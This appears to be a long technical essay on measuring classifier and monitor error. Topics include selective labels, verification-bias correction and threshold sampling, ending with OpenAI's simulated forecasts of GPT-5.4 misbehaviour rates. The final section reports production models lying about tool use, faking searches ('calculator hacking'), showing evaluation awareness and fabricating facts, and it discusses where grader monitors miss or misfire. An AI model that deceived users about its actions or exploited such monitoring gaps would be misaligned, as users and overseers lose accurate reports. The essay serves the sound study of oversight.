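The test used US census data for 50 states and five prediction tasks, such as income and employment. The researchers trained classifiers on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the labelled source, and estimated performance on 36,675 batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. They measured errors in units of the sampling noise in a batch. The average error was 1.62 when they assumed that accuracy had not changed, 1.08 when they calibrated on the source without weights, 1.04 with plain importance weighting, and 0.97 with PAPE.

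Random noise alone would produce an error of about 0.8 if nothing changed, so plain calibration had already removed most of the avoidable error. PAPE helped more with the largest errors, with a root-mean-square error of 1.28 compared with 1.75 for unweighted calibration. These gains are modest, and the results come from NannyML, a company that develops monitoring software. The positive class in the census tasks is also far more common than abuse on most services.

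PAPE assumes that an item's chance of being positive stays fixed and that the source covers every kind of live item. It also has all the difficulties of estimating weights. Białek and colleagues found that all the methods had larger errors on smaller batches, though they checked this on only one dataset.

### When averaging the confidence works

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, studied a simpler estimator that uses no weights. It estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence in each prediction, meaning its estimated probability of being right. They prove that this estimator is unbiased and consistent if the confidences are calibrated on the live data. They also derive an interval by treating each prediction as an independent coin toss with its own probability. In simulations with calibrated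 scores, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

To test covariate shift, the harder case, the researchers generated data with two input variables, trained seven kinds of model, and then increased the share of hard-to-predict points in batches of 500. The classes were separated by a straight line in one scenario and a ring in the other. After calibration on the original data, the average error was 1.3 percentage points with the line and 4.2 with the ring. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a learned threshold, had errors of 4.9 and 12.6 points with the same calibrated scores.

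The ring scenario contains both the best and the worst results for averaging.

| Model | Shift | True accuracy | Calibration error | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 80.1% | 0.1% | 1.4 points |
| Logistic regression | Largest | 51.8% | 27.2% | 26.8 points |
| XGBoost | None | 92.0% | 0.4% | 0.9 points |
| XGBoost | Largest | 87.0% | 0.8% | 1.0 points |

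Logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated before the shift. But its decision boundary is a straight line, so its confidence could not separate easy points from hard ones around a ring. When hard points became common, its average confidence must have stayed near 79% while its accuracy fell to chance level. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, could fit the ring, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Its remaining error of one percentage point is about what chance produces in a batch of 500.

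The intervals would not have helped with logistic regression. At an average confidence of 79%, the coin-toss interval for 500 predictions extends at most about 3.6 points either side, but the estimate was off by 27 points. Across models and degrees of shift, the estimate's error correlated with the calibration error at 0.98 or more. This is useful for research, but an operator can't measure calibration error on live traffic without labels.

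Kivimäki and colleagues stress that no such estimator is reliable under concept shift, and that a model's confidence means little on kinds of input that are new to it. Content monitors regularly face both problems, because their rules change and the people trying to evade them adapt. Reviewing a random sample of 200 alerts gives the share that are correct to within about 7 percentage points, whichever kind of shift has happened, provided the reviewers judge correctly.

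## Moderation and lending filters judged on the items they selected

Reviewing 200 random alerts shows what share of a filter's alerts are correct, but not what the filter let through. Many test sets have the same gap because a filter helped select their items. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes this gap to teams evaluating a new decision system on data they collected under the old one. The resulting errors can be large even if every label is right, and collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce them.

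### A new filter tested on the old filter's alerts

Suppose an old filter fires on 1% of traffic, and the team has stored only the items it flagged. A new filter fires on 60% of those items, so the team predicts a firing rate of 0.6%. That is correct only if the new filter never fires on anything the old one passed. If it fires on 0.5% of the passed items, the true rate is 0.6% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%, and reviewers receive nearly twice as many alerts as the team planned for.

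The stored alerts alone are compatible with any firing rate from 0.6% to 99.6%. A modest random sample of passed items narrows this range greatly. If the new filter fires on 10 of 2,000 sampled items, the 95% Wilson interval for its firing rate on passed items is 0.27% to 0.92%, which puts the overall rate between about 0.9% and 1.5%.

Testing classifiers on the old filter's alerts also distorts comparisons of their quality. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated this effect and measured it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. He generated 1,000 items at a time and kept the 500 that a classifier scored highest. A classifier with an AUC of 0.830 on random items had an AUC of 0.719 on items it had selected itself and 0.936 on items selected by an equally good but uncorrelated classifier.

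An old filter and a new one of equal quality could therefore appear to differ greatly in quality. The items the old filter selected all have high scores from it, so those scores do little to separate them, while an unrelated filter adds new information. But new filters often learn from similar data to old ones. When Cook selected items by the sum of the tested classifier's score and an equally informative second score, the AUC fell to 0.683. An evaluator who doesn't know how closely two filters are related can't predict the direction of the error.

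### OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter whose scores were used to help select the data for labelling. OpenAI built it to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the items with the latest version of the classifier. They then picked some items for labelling at random, some from those scoring above a threshold, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Finally, they reweighted the selection by metadata to make it more varied.

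To test this procedure, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production items, and the researchers labelled about 2,000 of these and added those to the training data. In a parallel run, they chose the 2,000 items at random.

| Label | Random items | Selected items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |
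| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hate with threats of violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

A new filter that agreed perfectly with these labels would fire on 40% of the selected items but only 3.4% of traffic. The ratios range from 12 to 22, so no single correction factor would work for every category. The random-sample figures for rare categories are also uncertain. If they cover all three rounds (about 6,000 items), 0.03% is two items. Elsewhere the researchers report 0.017% for threatening hate and 0.04% for self-harm in sampled prompts, about half the rates in the table.

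Randomly chosen items are the useful ones for predicting a firing rate. If a team knows how likely every item was to be sampled, it can also use the others by weighting them as YouTube does.

Markov and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on public data did poorly on production traffic. Production texts were usually much longer and contained few-shot prompts (prompts that include worked examples of a task), while public datasets often consisted of short texts from sources like Wikipedia and Twitter. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall (the true positive rate) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

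| Training data | Sexual content | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 production examples | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Production examples made by far the biggest difference for self-harm, although the exact scores may be noisy. They come from about 5,500 production items, and a random sample of that size would contain only about five self-harm items.

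These scores measure how well a classifier ranks items, so they can't be converted into firing rates. But the researchers found one flaw that would affect the firing rate directly. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" character, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Some programming languages use it to mark comments, so a service for programmers might have had many false alerts that wouldn't have appeared in a test on ordinary prose.

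The classifier even influenced which of the annotators' labels were audited. For each category, auditors rechecked ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The second group helped estimate how much undesired content the annotators had missed, but the audit could not include missed items that the classifier had scored at 50% or below.

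### Labels on one side of a decision

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such data selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and links it to verification bias in medicine, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, usually those whose first test looked worrying. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the affected fields. Unlike lenders, moderation teams often lack labels for most of the items their filter lets through, because reviewers read the flagged items and seldom read the rest.

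*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only if the item is accepted. A reviewer can still read a harmful message that slipped past a filter. But if a filter blocks a question before the chatbot answers it, a second monitor has no answer to score. Firing rates can be calculated without labels, so missing labels affect only estimates of the base rate and the true and false positive rates.

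*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on the problem, because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% for the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo had accepted in the normal way. An analyst who saw only the normally accepted applicants would have greatly underestimated the base rate among all applicants.

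Selection within this dataset can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in it had defaulted, the overall default rate would be 58%. The researchers put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20–40%, so the dataset may include only some of the rejected applications. At those acceptance rates, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have to default to bring the overall rate to 66%.

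### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Reject inference means guessing the missing outcomes for rejected applicants and adding them to the data. A lender can mark every rejected applicant as a default. It can also train a model on accepted applicants and use its scores to label the rejected ones. Parcelling, a more cautious method, groups rejected applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

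All these methods depend on an assumption about how rejected applicants differ from accepted ones with the same recorded features. If acceptance depended only on those features, the two groups don't differ systematically, and statisticians call the labels "missing at random". If loan officers also turned people down for unrecorded reasons, such as a court judgment, rejected applicants may be riskier than they look. The lender usually can't find out which is true, because checking would require the missing labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes more generally that data with outcomes only for selected cases don't determine a model's average loss without further assumptions.

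De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when every relevant feature has been recorded. For example, if a lender has always rejected applicants with a certain profile, reweighting the accepted applicants can't correct for the gap, because none of them has that profile.

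Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to compare methods. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Marking all rejected applicants as defaults lowered it to 0.668. The researchers' own method raised it to 0.817. It labelled only rejected applicants who were neither very similar to the accepted ones nor very different from them, and only when a simple model was confident of the label.

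Missing labels had a larger effect on estimates of a model's performance. When the researchers judged models on accepted applicants alone, the estimated AUC was typically off by 0.123, and importance weighting was no better, at 0.128. They reduced the error to 0.011 by drawing random outcomes for the rejected applicants from an earlier model's default probabilities, calculating the AUC across all applicants, and averaging over many draws.

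That result is impressive, but it depends on the earlier model being roughly right about people whose repayment nobody observed. The method did less well on simulated data, where the estimate based on accepted applicants was that 1.4% of future loans would go bad, and the true figure was about 21%. Drawing outcomes for rejected applicants cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still serious.

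### Auditing what the filter passed

A moderation team can often avoid such guesses by reading some of the items the filter passed. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 10,000 items, and reviewers find that 120 of the 200 are bad. They also audit a random 490 of the 9,800 unflagged items and find 5 bad ones. The audit covered one unflagged item in twenty, so those 5 represent about 100 bad items that the filter missed. The filter therefore caught about 120 of 220 bad items, a recall of 55%. Counting only the reviewed items would give 120 of 125, or 96%.

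This is the Begg–Greenes correction, which its inventors developed for medical tests. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of reviewed items in each group that are bad, then

recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

In the example, the correction also lowers the false positive rate from 14% to 0.8% but leaves the firing rate at 2%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests at once, and a service with several filters could use the same approach.

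The correction is valid if the reviewed items in each group represent the unreviewed ones, as they do in a random audit. User complaints contain far more bad items than ordinary unflagged traffic, so treating them as a random audit would make recall look much too low.

The result can depend strongly on a few missed cases. In the example, recall would be 60% if the audit had found 4 bad items, 50% if it had found 6, and 100% if it had found none. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows this sensitivity in simulated studies of 5,000 patients, in which doctors verified 10%, mostly those with high test results. The true AUC was 0.750, but corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

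Verifying more patients helped only when it uncovered missed cases. When doctors in the simulation verified 60% of patients but almost none with low test results, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. One published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered it to 70%. Another, on heart scans, found 32 missed cases and had an estimate of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that estimate only to 68% or 62%.

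### How many alerts to label

*Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) works out how to divide a labelling budget between flagged and unflagged items. Its example is a Yahoo Mail classifier that detects a rare type of email. A random sample of 5,000 emails contained 138 correct alerts, 22 false alerts and 108 missed emails, giving a precision of 86.3% (±5.3 percentage points) and a recall of 56.1% (±6.2).

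Oversampling flagged emails always narrows the interval for precision. The interval for recall is narrowest when the ratio of flagged to unflagged emails labeled is √(Ω₀/Ω₁), where Ω₁ is the odds that a flagged email belongs to the class and Ω₀ is the same odds for an unflagged one. For this classifier, that ratio is about one flagged email for every 16 unflagged ones. The researchers calculate that labeling 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would bring both margins of error within 5 points.

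Oversampling accounts for little of the improvement in the recall estimate. The formula also uses the known share of email that the classifier flags, as post-stratification does, and this alone would bring the margin of error for recall within 5 points with about 4,700 labels. Oversampling reduces the labels needed to 4,605. It helps more with the precision estimate, where it narrows the margin from about 5.5 points to 4.2.

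In the moderation example, the same formula gives a 95% interval for recall of 33% to 74%. The reviewers labelled one flagged item for every 2.5 unflagged ones. The best ratio is one for every 12, but using it for the same 690 labels would narrow the interval only to 35% to 73%. To estimate recall to within about 10 points, the team would need to audit around 2,500 unflagged items. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the 95% intervals contained the true value in about 93–96% of cases, but the underlying approximation needs at least five to ten items of each kind, so an audit that finds only 5 bad items barely meets the minimum.

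### Thresholds set on a finite sample

Even with perfect labels, the items used to set a threshold can mislead an operator. Suppose the operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and has 5,000 random harmless items. The natural choice is to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, so that the filter fires on exactly 0.1% of the sample. A different 5,000 items would have produced a different threshold.

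To find the likely error, replace each score with the share of harmless traffic that scores at least as high. If ties are rare, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any filter. Setting the threshold at the k-th highest of n scores therefore makes the true false positive rate the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows the distribution

Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The true rate averages k/(n + 1), very close to the target. But with k = 5 and n = 5,000, 95% of thresholds have a true rate between 0.03% and 0.20%, and 44% have a rate above the 0.1% target. Anthropic's two classifier systems with thresholds set on WildChat both refused less production traffic than their target. If only a few conversations determined those thresholds, chance alone could have produced the gaps.

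The same law appears in conformal prediction, a set of methods that use held-out data to give predictions a chosen error rate. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the law to Vovk (2012). The variance given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that the typical relative error for a rare event is about 1/√k, where k is the number of items above the threshold. That number therefore matters much more than the sample size.

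*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) concludes that 1,000 calibration items are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target error rate of 10%, because about 100 items lie beyond the cutoff and the true rate will usually be between 8% and 12%. At a target of 0.1%, the cutoff is the highest score, and the true rate could be from 0.003% to 0.37%.

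An operator who needs a firm limit has to choose a stricter threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found that thresholds chosen in the usual way exceeded a 5% limit in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets. Cross-validation did no better. Their method uses the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit acceptably small.

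With 5,000 harmless items, a false positive limit of 0.1% and an accepted 5% risk of exceeding it, the method sets the threshold at the second-highest score. The risk of exceeding the limit is then 4%, but the average false positive rate is only 0.04%, so the filter misses more harmful items than it would at the 0.1% limit. With fewer than 2,995 harmless items, even the highest score is too low a threshold to keep the risk within 5%.

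Choosing the best of many classifiers on the same data adds another error to the measured false positive rate. Suppose a team tests 20 classifiers on 5,000 harmless items, and each has a true false positive rate of 0.1%. Each classifier produces five false alerts on average, but if their mistakes are independent, the one with the fewest produces only 1.4 on average. If the team selects that one, it reports a rate of about 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. Similar classifiers make similar mistakes, which reduces the error, but only a fresh sample removes it, because the chosen classifier would again average five false alerts on 5,000 new items.

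### Users who rephrase or leave

A filter can also change the traffic it receives. Suppose that in a shadow deployment a filter fires on 1,000 of 100,000 messages. When it starts blocking, users rephrase and resend 60% of the blocked messages, and the filter blocks half of those attempts. The first 1,000 blocks lead to 300 more, which lead to another 90, and so on, for a total of about 1,430. This raises the firing rate from 1.0% to 1.4%.

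The firing rate could also fall. If a group of users who send 2% of the messages and cause half of the alerts leaves the service, the rate drops to about 0.5%. Shadow deployment can't reveal either effect. An operator could measure both by turning on blocking for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest.

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they are applied to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the framework, which comes from Perdomo and colleagues. Each model θ produces its own distribution of traffic, D(θ). A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the traffic it produces gives the same model.

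Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how much the traffic changes when the model changes, β how much the training signal changes when the traffic changes, and γ how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the ratio is 0.5, each round of retraining changes the model by at most half as much as the previous round. The firing rate may then settle too, but not necessarily near its level before launch.

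This result assumes that the operator sees a label for every item. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. Every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's first model accepts only one type of applicant, which makes up 10% of the total. Every accepted applicant repays, so retraining makes the model more confident in its rule. A model trained on everyone would have accepted all applicants, but this lender rejects the other 90% forever and has no data that could reveal the mistake.

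To solve this, the researchers assume the worst outcome for rejected applicants within limits that the lender considers plausible. In their lending experiment, this method performed almost as well as having all the labels. A moderation team can often do better by reading a random sample of blocked messages, which provides the labels without letting the messages through.

### Drawing again after a rejection

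When a filter rejects an output, some systems have the model write new ones until the filter accepts one. Suppose a test with one output per prompt finds that the filter accepts 50%. If every prompt had a 50% acceptance rate, the system would need an average of two outputs per prompt. But if half the prompts have a 90% rate and the other half 10%, the first half need 1.1 outputs on average and the second half need 10, so the overall average is 5.6.

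The average of 1/a, where a is a prompt's acceptance rate, is at least 1 divided by the average of a, and a few prompts with very low acceptance rates can account for most of it. If 1% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.1%, they add ten draws to the overall mean.

Redrawing also changes the firing rate, because difficult prompts contribute more outputs. In the example, the filter rejects 4.6 of every 5.6 outputs, or 82%, although it rejected 50% in the test. A limit of five draws per prompt would reduce the average from 5.6 draws to 2.6, but about 30% of prompts would never get an accepted answer.

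Distinguishing these two situations requires testing two outputs per prompt. If every prompt had a 50% acceptance rate, the filter would reject both outputs for 25% of prompts, compared with 41% in the mixed example. The test should use prompts in the proportions that users send them, because prompts that testers chose for causing trouble would greatly inflate the estimated number of redraws.

Redrawing also gives the filter more chances to miss a harmful answer. If a prompt always produces harmful answers and the filter misses 5% of them independently, a single draw lets a harmful answer through 5% of the time. Allowing up to five draws raises that to 23%.

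## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4 misbehaviour rates from older conversations

A monitor that reads a chatbot's answers can't run on a new model's traffic until people are using the model. Williams and colleagues therefore have the new model answer old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. Their main test was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They forecast how often it would misbehave in 20 ways, such as writing hateful text or lying about its use of tools, and later checked the forecasts against real conversations. The method has five steps:

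1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real service.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and count the share of replies on which it fires. That share is the forecast.
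5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The researchers write "5.4 → 5.2" when GPT-5.4 answers conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. GPT-5.4 writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies in the prefix come from GPT-5.2. The simulation therefore misses any difference in how users would have reacted if GPT-5.4 had written those earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

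Williams, Raymond and Carroll published a precursor on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become far more common. It also described "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

### What the graders count

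Each grader is GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for one category. It labels only the last reply. For misalignment categories such as lying about tools, it also reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering.

A grader is therefore a monitor, and the forecast predicts how often it fires, not how often the misbehaviour occurs. Running the same grader after release can't reveal its mistakes, because it would repeat them.

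OpenAI has reported such mistakes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes a poor score on a hate benchmark to requests to translate hateful text, a task that company policy allows. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than other graders.

Grader error cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same in the simulation and in production, and it may not be. OpenAI strips identifying details from conversations before using them. A production reply answers the user's original message, while a simulated reply answers the stripped version, so the stripping could affect their grading differently. OpenAI suspected that the stripping was causing the grader to wrongly flag replies for fabricated facts, possibly at different rates for different models.

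### Forecasts made blind, but after release

The study used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers excluded private and business traffic, employees' chats, conversations with the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. They studied only "Thinking" models.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March, just before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the revision. But GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks by then, so the new forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

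The revision didn't always make the forecast more accurate. The system card published at release implied that 46.6 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the 63.4 that the graders later found.

### How close the forecasts came

To compare forecasts for common and rare misbehaviour, the researchers use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

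error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. The ratio would be infinite when a grader never fires, so the researchers calculate the rate for K alerts in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero alerts in 200,000 replies then count as 0.25 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across all three releases. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. It also shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's production rate would continue.

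| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
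| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost the entire increase. The forecast for calculator hacking would have badly misled anyone planning to review those alerts, because it implies about 12 alerts in 700,000 replies, while the actual rate implies about 246.

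Over 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates (20 categories in each of three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the two rates was 0.91. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

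### The old rate as a rival

Assuming that nothing will change costs nothing, so a simulation has to beat that assumption to be worth running. The researchers registered this as their main hypothesis. For each category, they scored a forecast p against K alerts in N replies with the negative log-likelihood per reply:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers tested the difference by recalculating the average under every possible way of flipping the signs of the 20 category differences. About 66% of these combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.66), so the test provides no evidence that simulation beats the old rate overall.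 The two methods' median errors are also nearly tied, at about 1.5× each.

The average depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts was larger than its whole deficit, and its gain on lying about tools was almost as large. A copying error also affected the comparison, because the registered baseline listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation came out slightly ahead on average (p = 0.20), and the correction alone put it behind. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it even though this worsened their method's result.

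OpenAI points out that the simulation does better where rates changed a lot. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI presents the comparison for the categories that changed, which it considers the most important to get right.

That is a reasonable priority, but the comparison has a selection effect that favours the simulation. It covers only the 11 categories where the old rate was wrong by at least 1.5×. An evaluator can't identify those categories before release, but can see where the simulation disagrees with the old rate. By the published rates, the two differed by at least 1.5× in eight categories. The simulation was closer in four of them (violent wrongdoing, lying about tools, needless requests for confirmation, and awareness of being evaluated), and the old rate was closer in the other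 four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking, and claims of real-world experience). Eight categories are too few to settle much, but they give no reason to trust the simulated rate over the old one whenever the two disagree.

### Prompts chosen for being difficult

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "Challenging Prompts", which are production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 categories. The researchers compared how well these tests and the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour rate would rise or fall from one model to the next.

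When the rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases across all categories. In the categories that both methods cover, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54% but not the comparison with old rates. The gap between the two numbers comes partly from the three extremism cases out of 13. No model had produced any extremist output on the Challenging Prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong. This is a weakness of a small test set. In the other ten cases, though, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging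 Prompts seven times, a much smaller gap.

Challenging Prompts are not meant to measure how common misbehaviour is. To get rates from them, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

log(production rate) = α log(test failure rate) + β

OpenAI fitted the line's two unknowns to only three earlier models, so its predictions could easily be wrong. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the true rate was 11.4.

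The simulation had the better score in six of the nine categories. In the registered April analysis, this looked like strong evidence (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error in their calculation of the Challenging Prompts rates. Correcting it improved the rival forecasts and raised p to 0.047, because 24 of the 512 ways to flip the signs of the nine score differences now favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat this result as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release had p = 0.13.

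### Different conversations or an unfaithful copy

A simulation can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. The researchers could separate these errors once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, by having it answer its own users' prefixes again. This gives a third rate, 5.4 → 5.4, which lies between the forecast and the outcome:

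forecast/actual = [rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate]

In the first ratio, the model and the simulated environment are the same, so any difference comes from the prefixes. In the second, the prefixes come from the same traffic, so any difference comes from the environment or chance. The two errors can cancel if they are in opposite directions.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5×, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

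Chance can't explain that error. OpenAI gives a formula for how far two counts with the same underlying rate are likely to differ. In about 90% of cases, the ratio of the measured rates should be within a factor of

exp(1.645/√k), where 1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂

and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of alerts. If the simulation used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast for calculator hacking was based on about three alerts. Combined with about 246 in production, this gives a factor of 2.6. (The formula is only rough for such small counts.) To keep chance below 1.5×, a simulation needs about 17 alerts even if the production count is very large. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, that takes about 170,000 replies.

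Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking also requires a browser tool, and a model can't misuse that tool in the normal way if the simulated version behaves differently.

An operator can measure the environment's error before release by simulating the old model on its own traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI found a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

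OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's production rate. If the artificial environment distorts both simulated rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But the same correction lowers the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to 8.0, when the actual rate was 11.4. Over the nine categories with published figures, it reduces the geometric mean error only from about 1.48× to 1.39×. The correction fails whenever the new model responds to the artificial environment differently from the old one.

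OpenAI has had few chances to check these findings on later models. It changed the simulation so much after GPT-5.5's release that it could not fairly compare that model's forecasts with the outcomes. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more rule-breaking sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI tested each category for change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so roughly one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

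### Misbehaviour without a grader

Graders count only the kinds of behaviour described to them, so the researchers use an automated search to find new kinds in the simulated replies. The search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour before release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was later least accurate for this same behaviour, which suggests that a simulation may reveal a problem even when it can't accurately estimate how often the problem occurs.

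The search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The researchers assumed that the search detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out any above that rate with 95% confidence. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about the search, and the only real evidence for that assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

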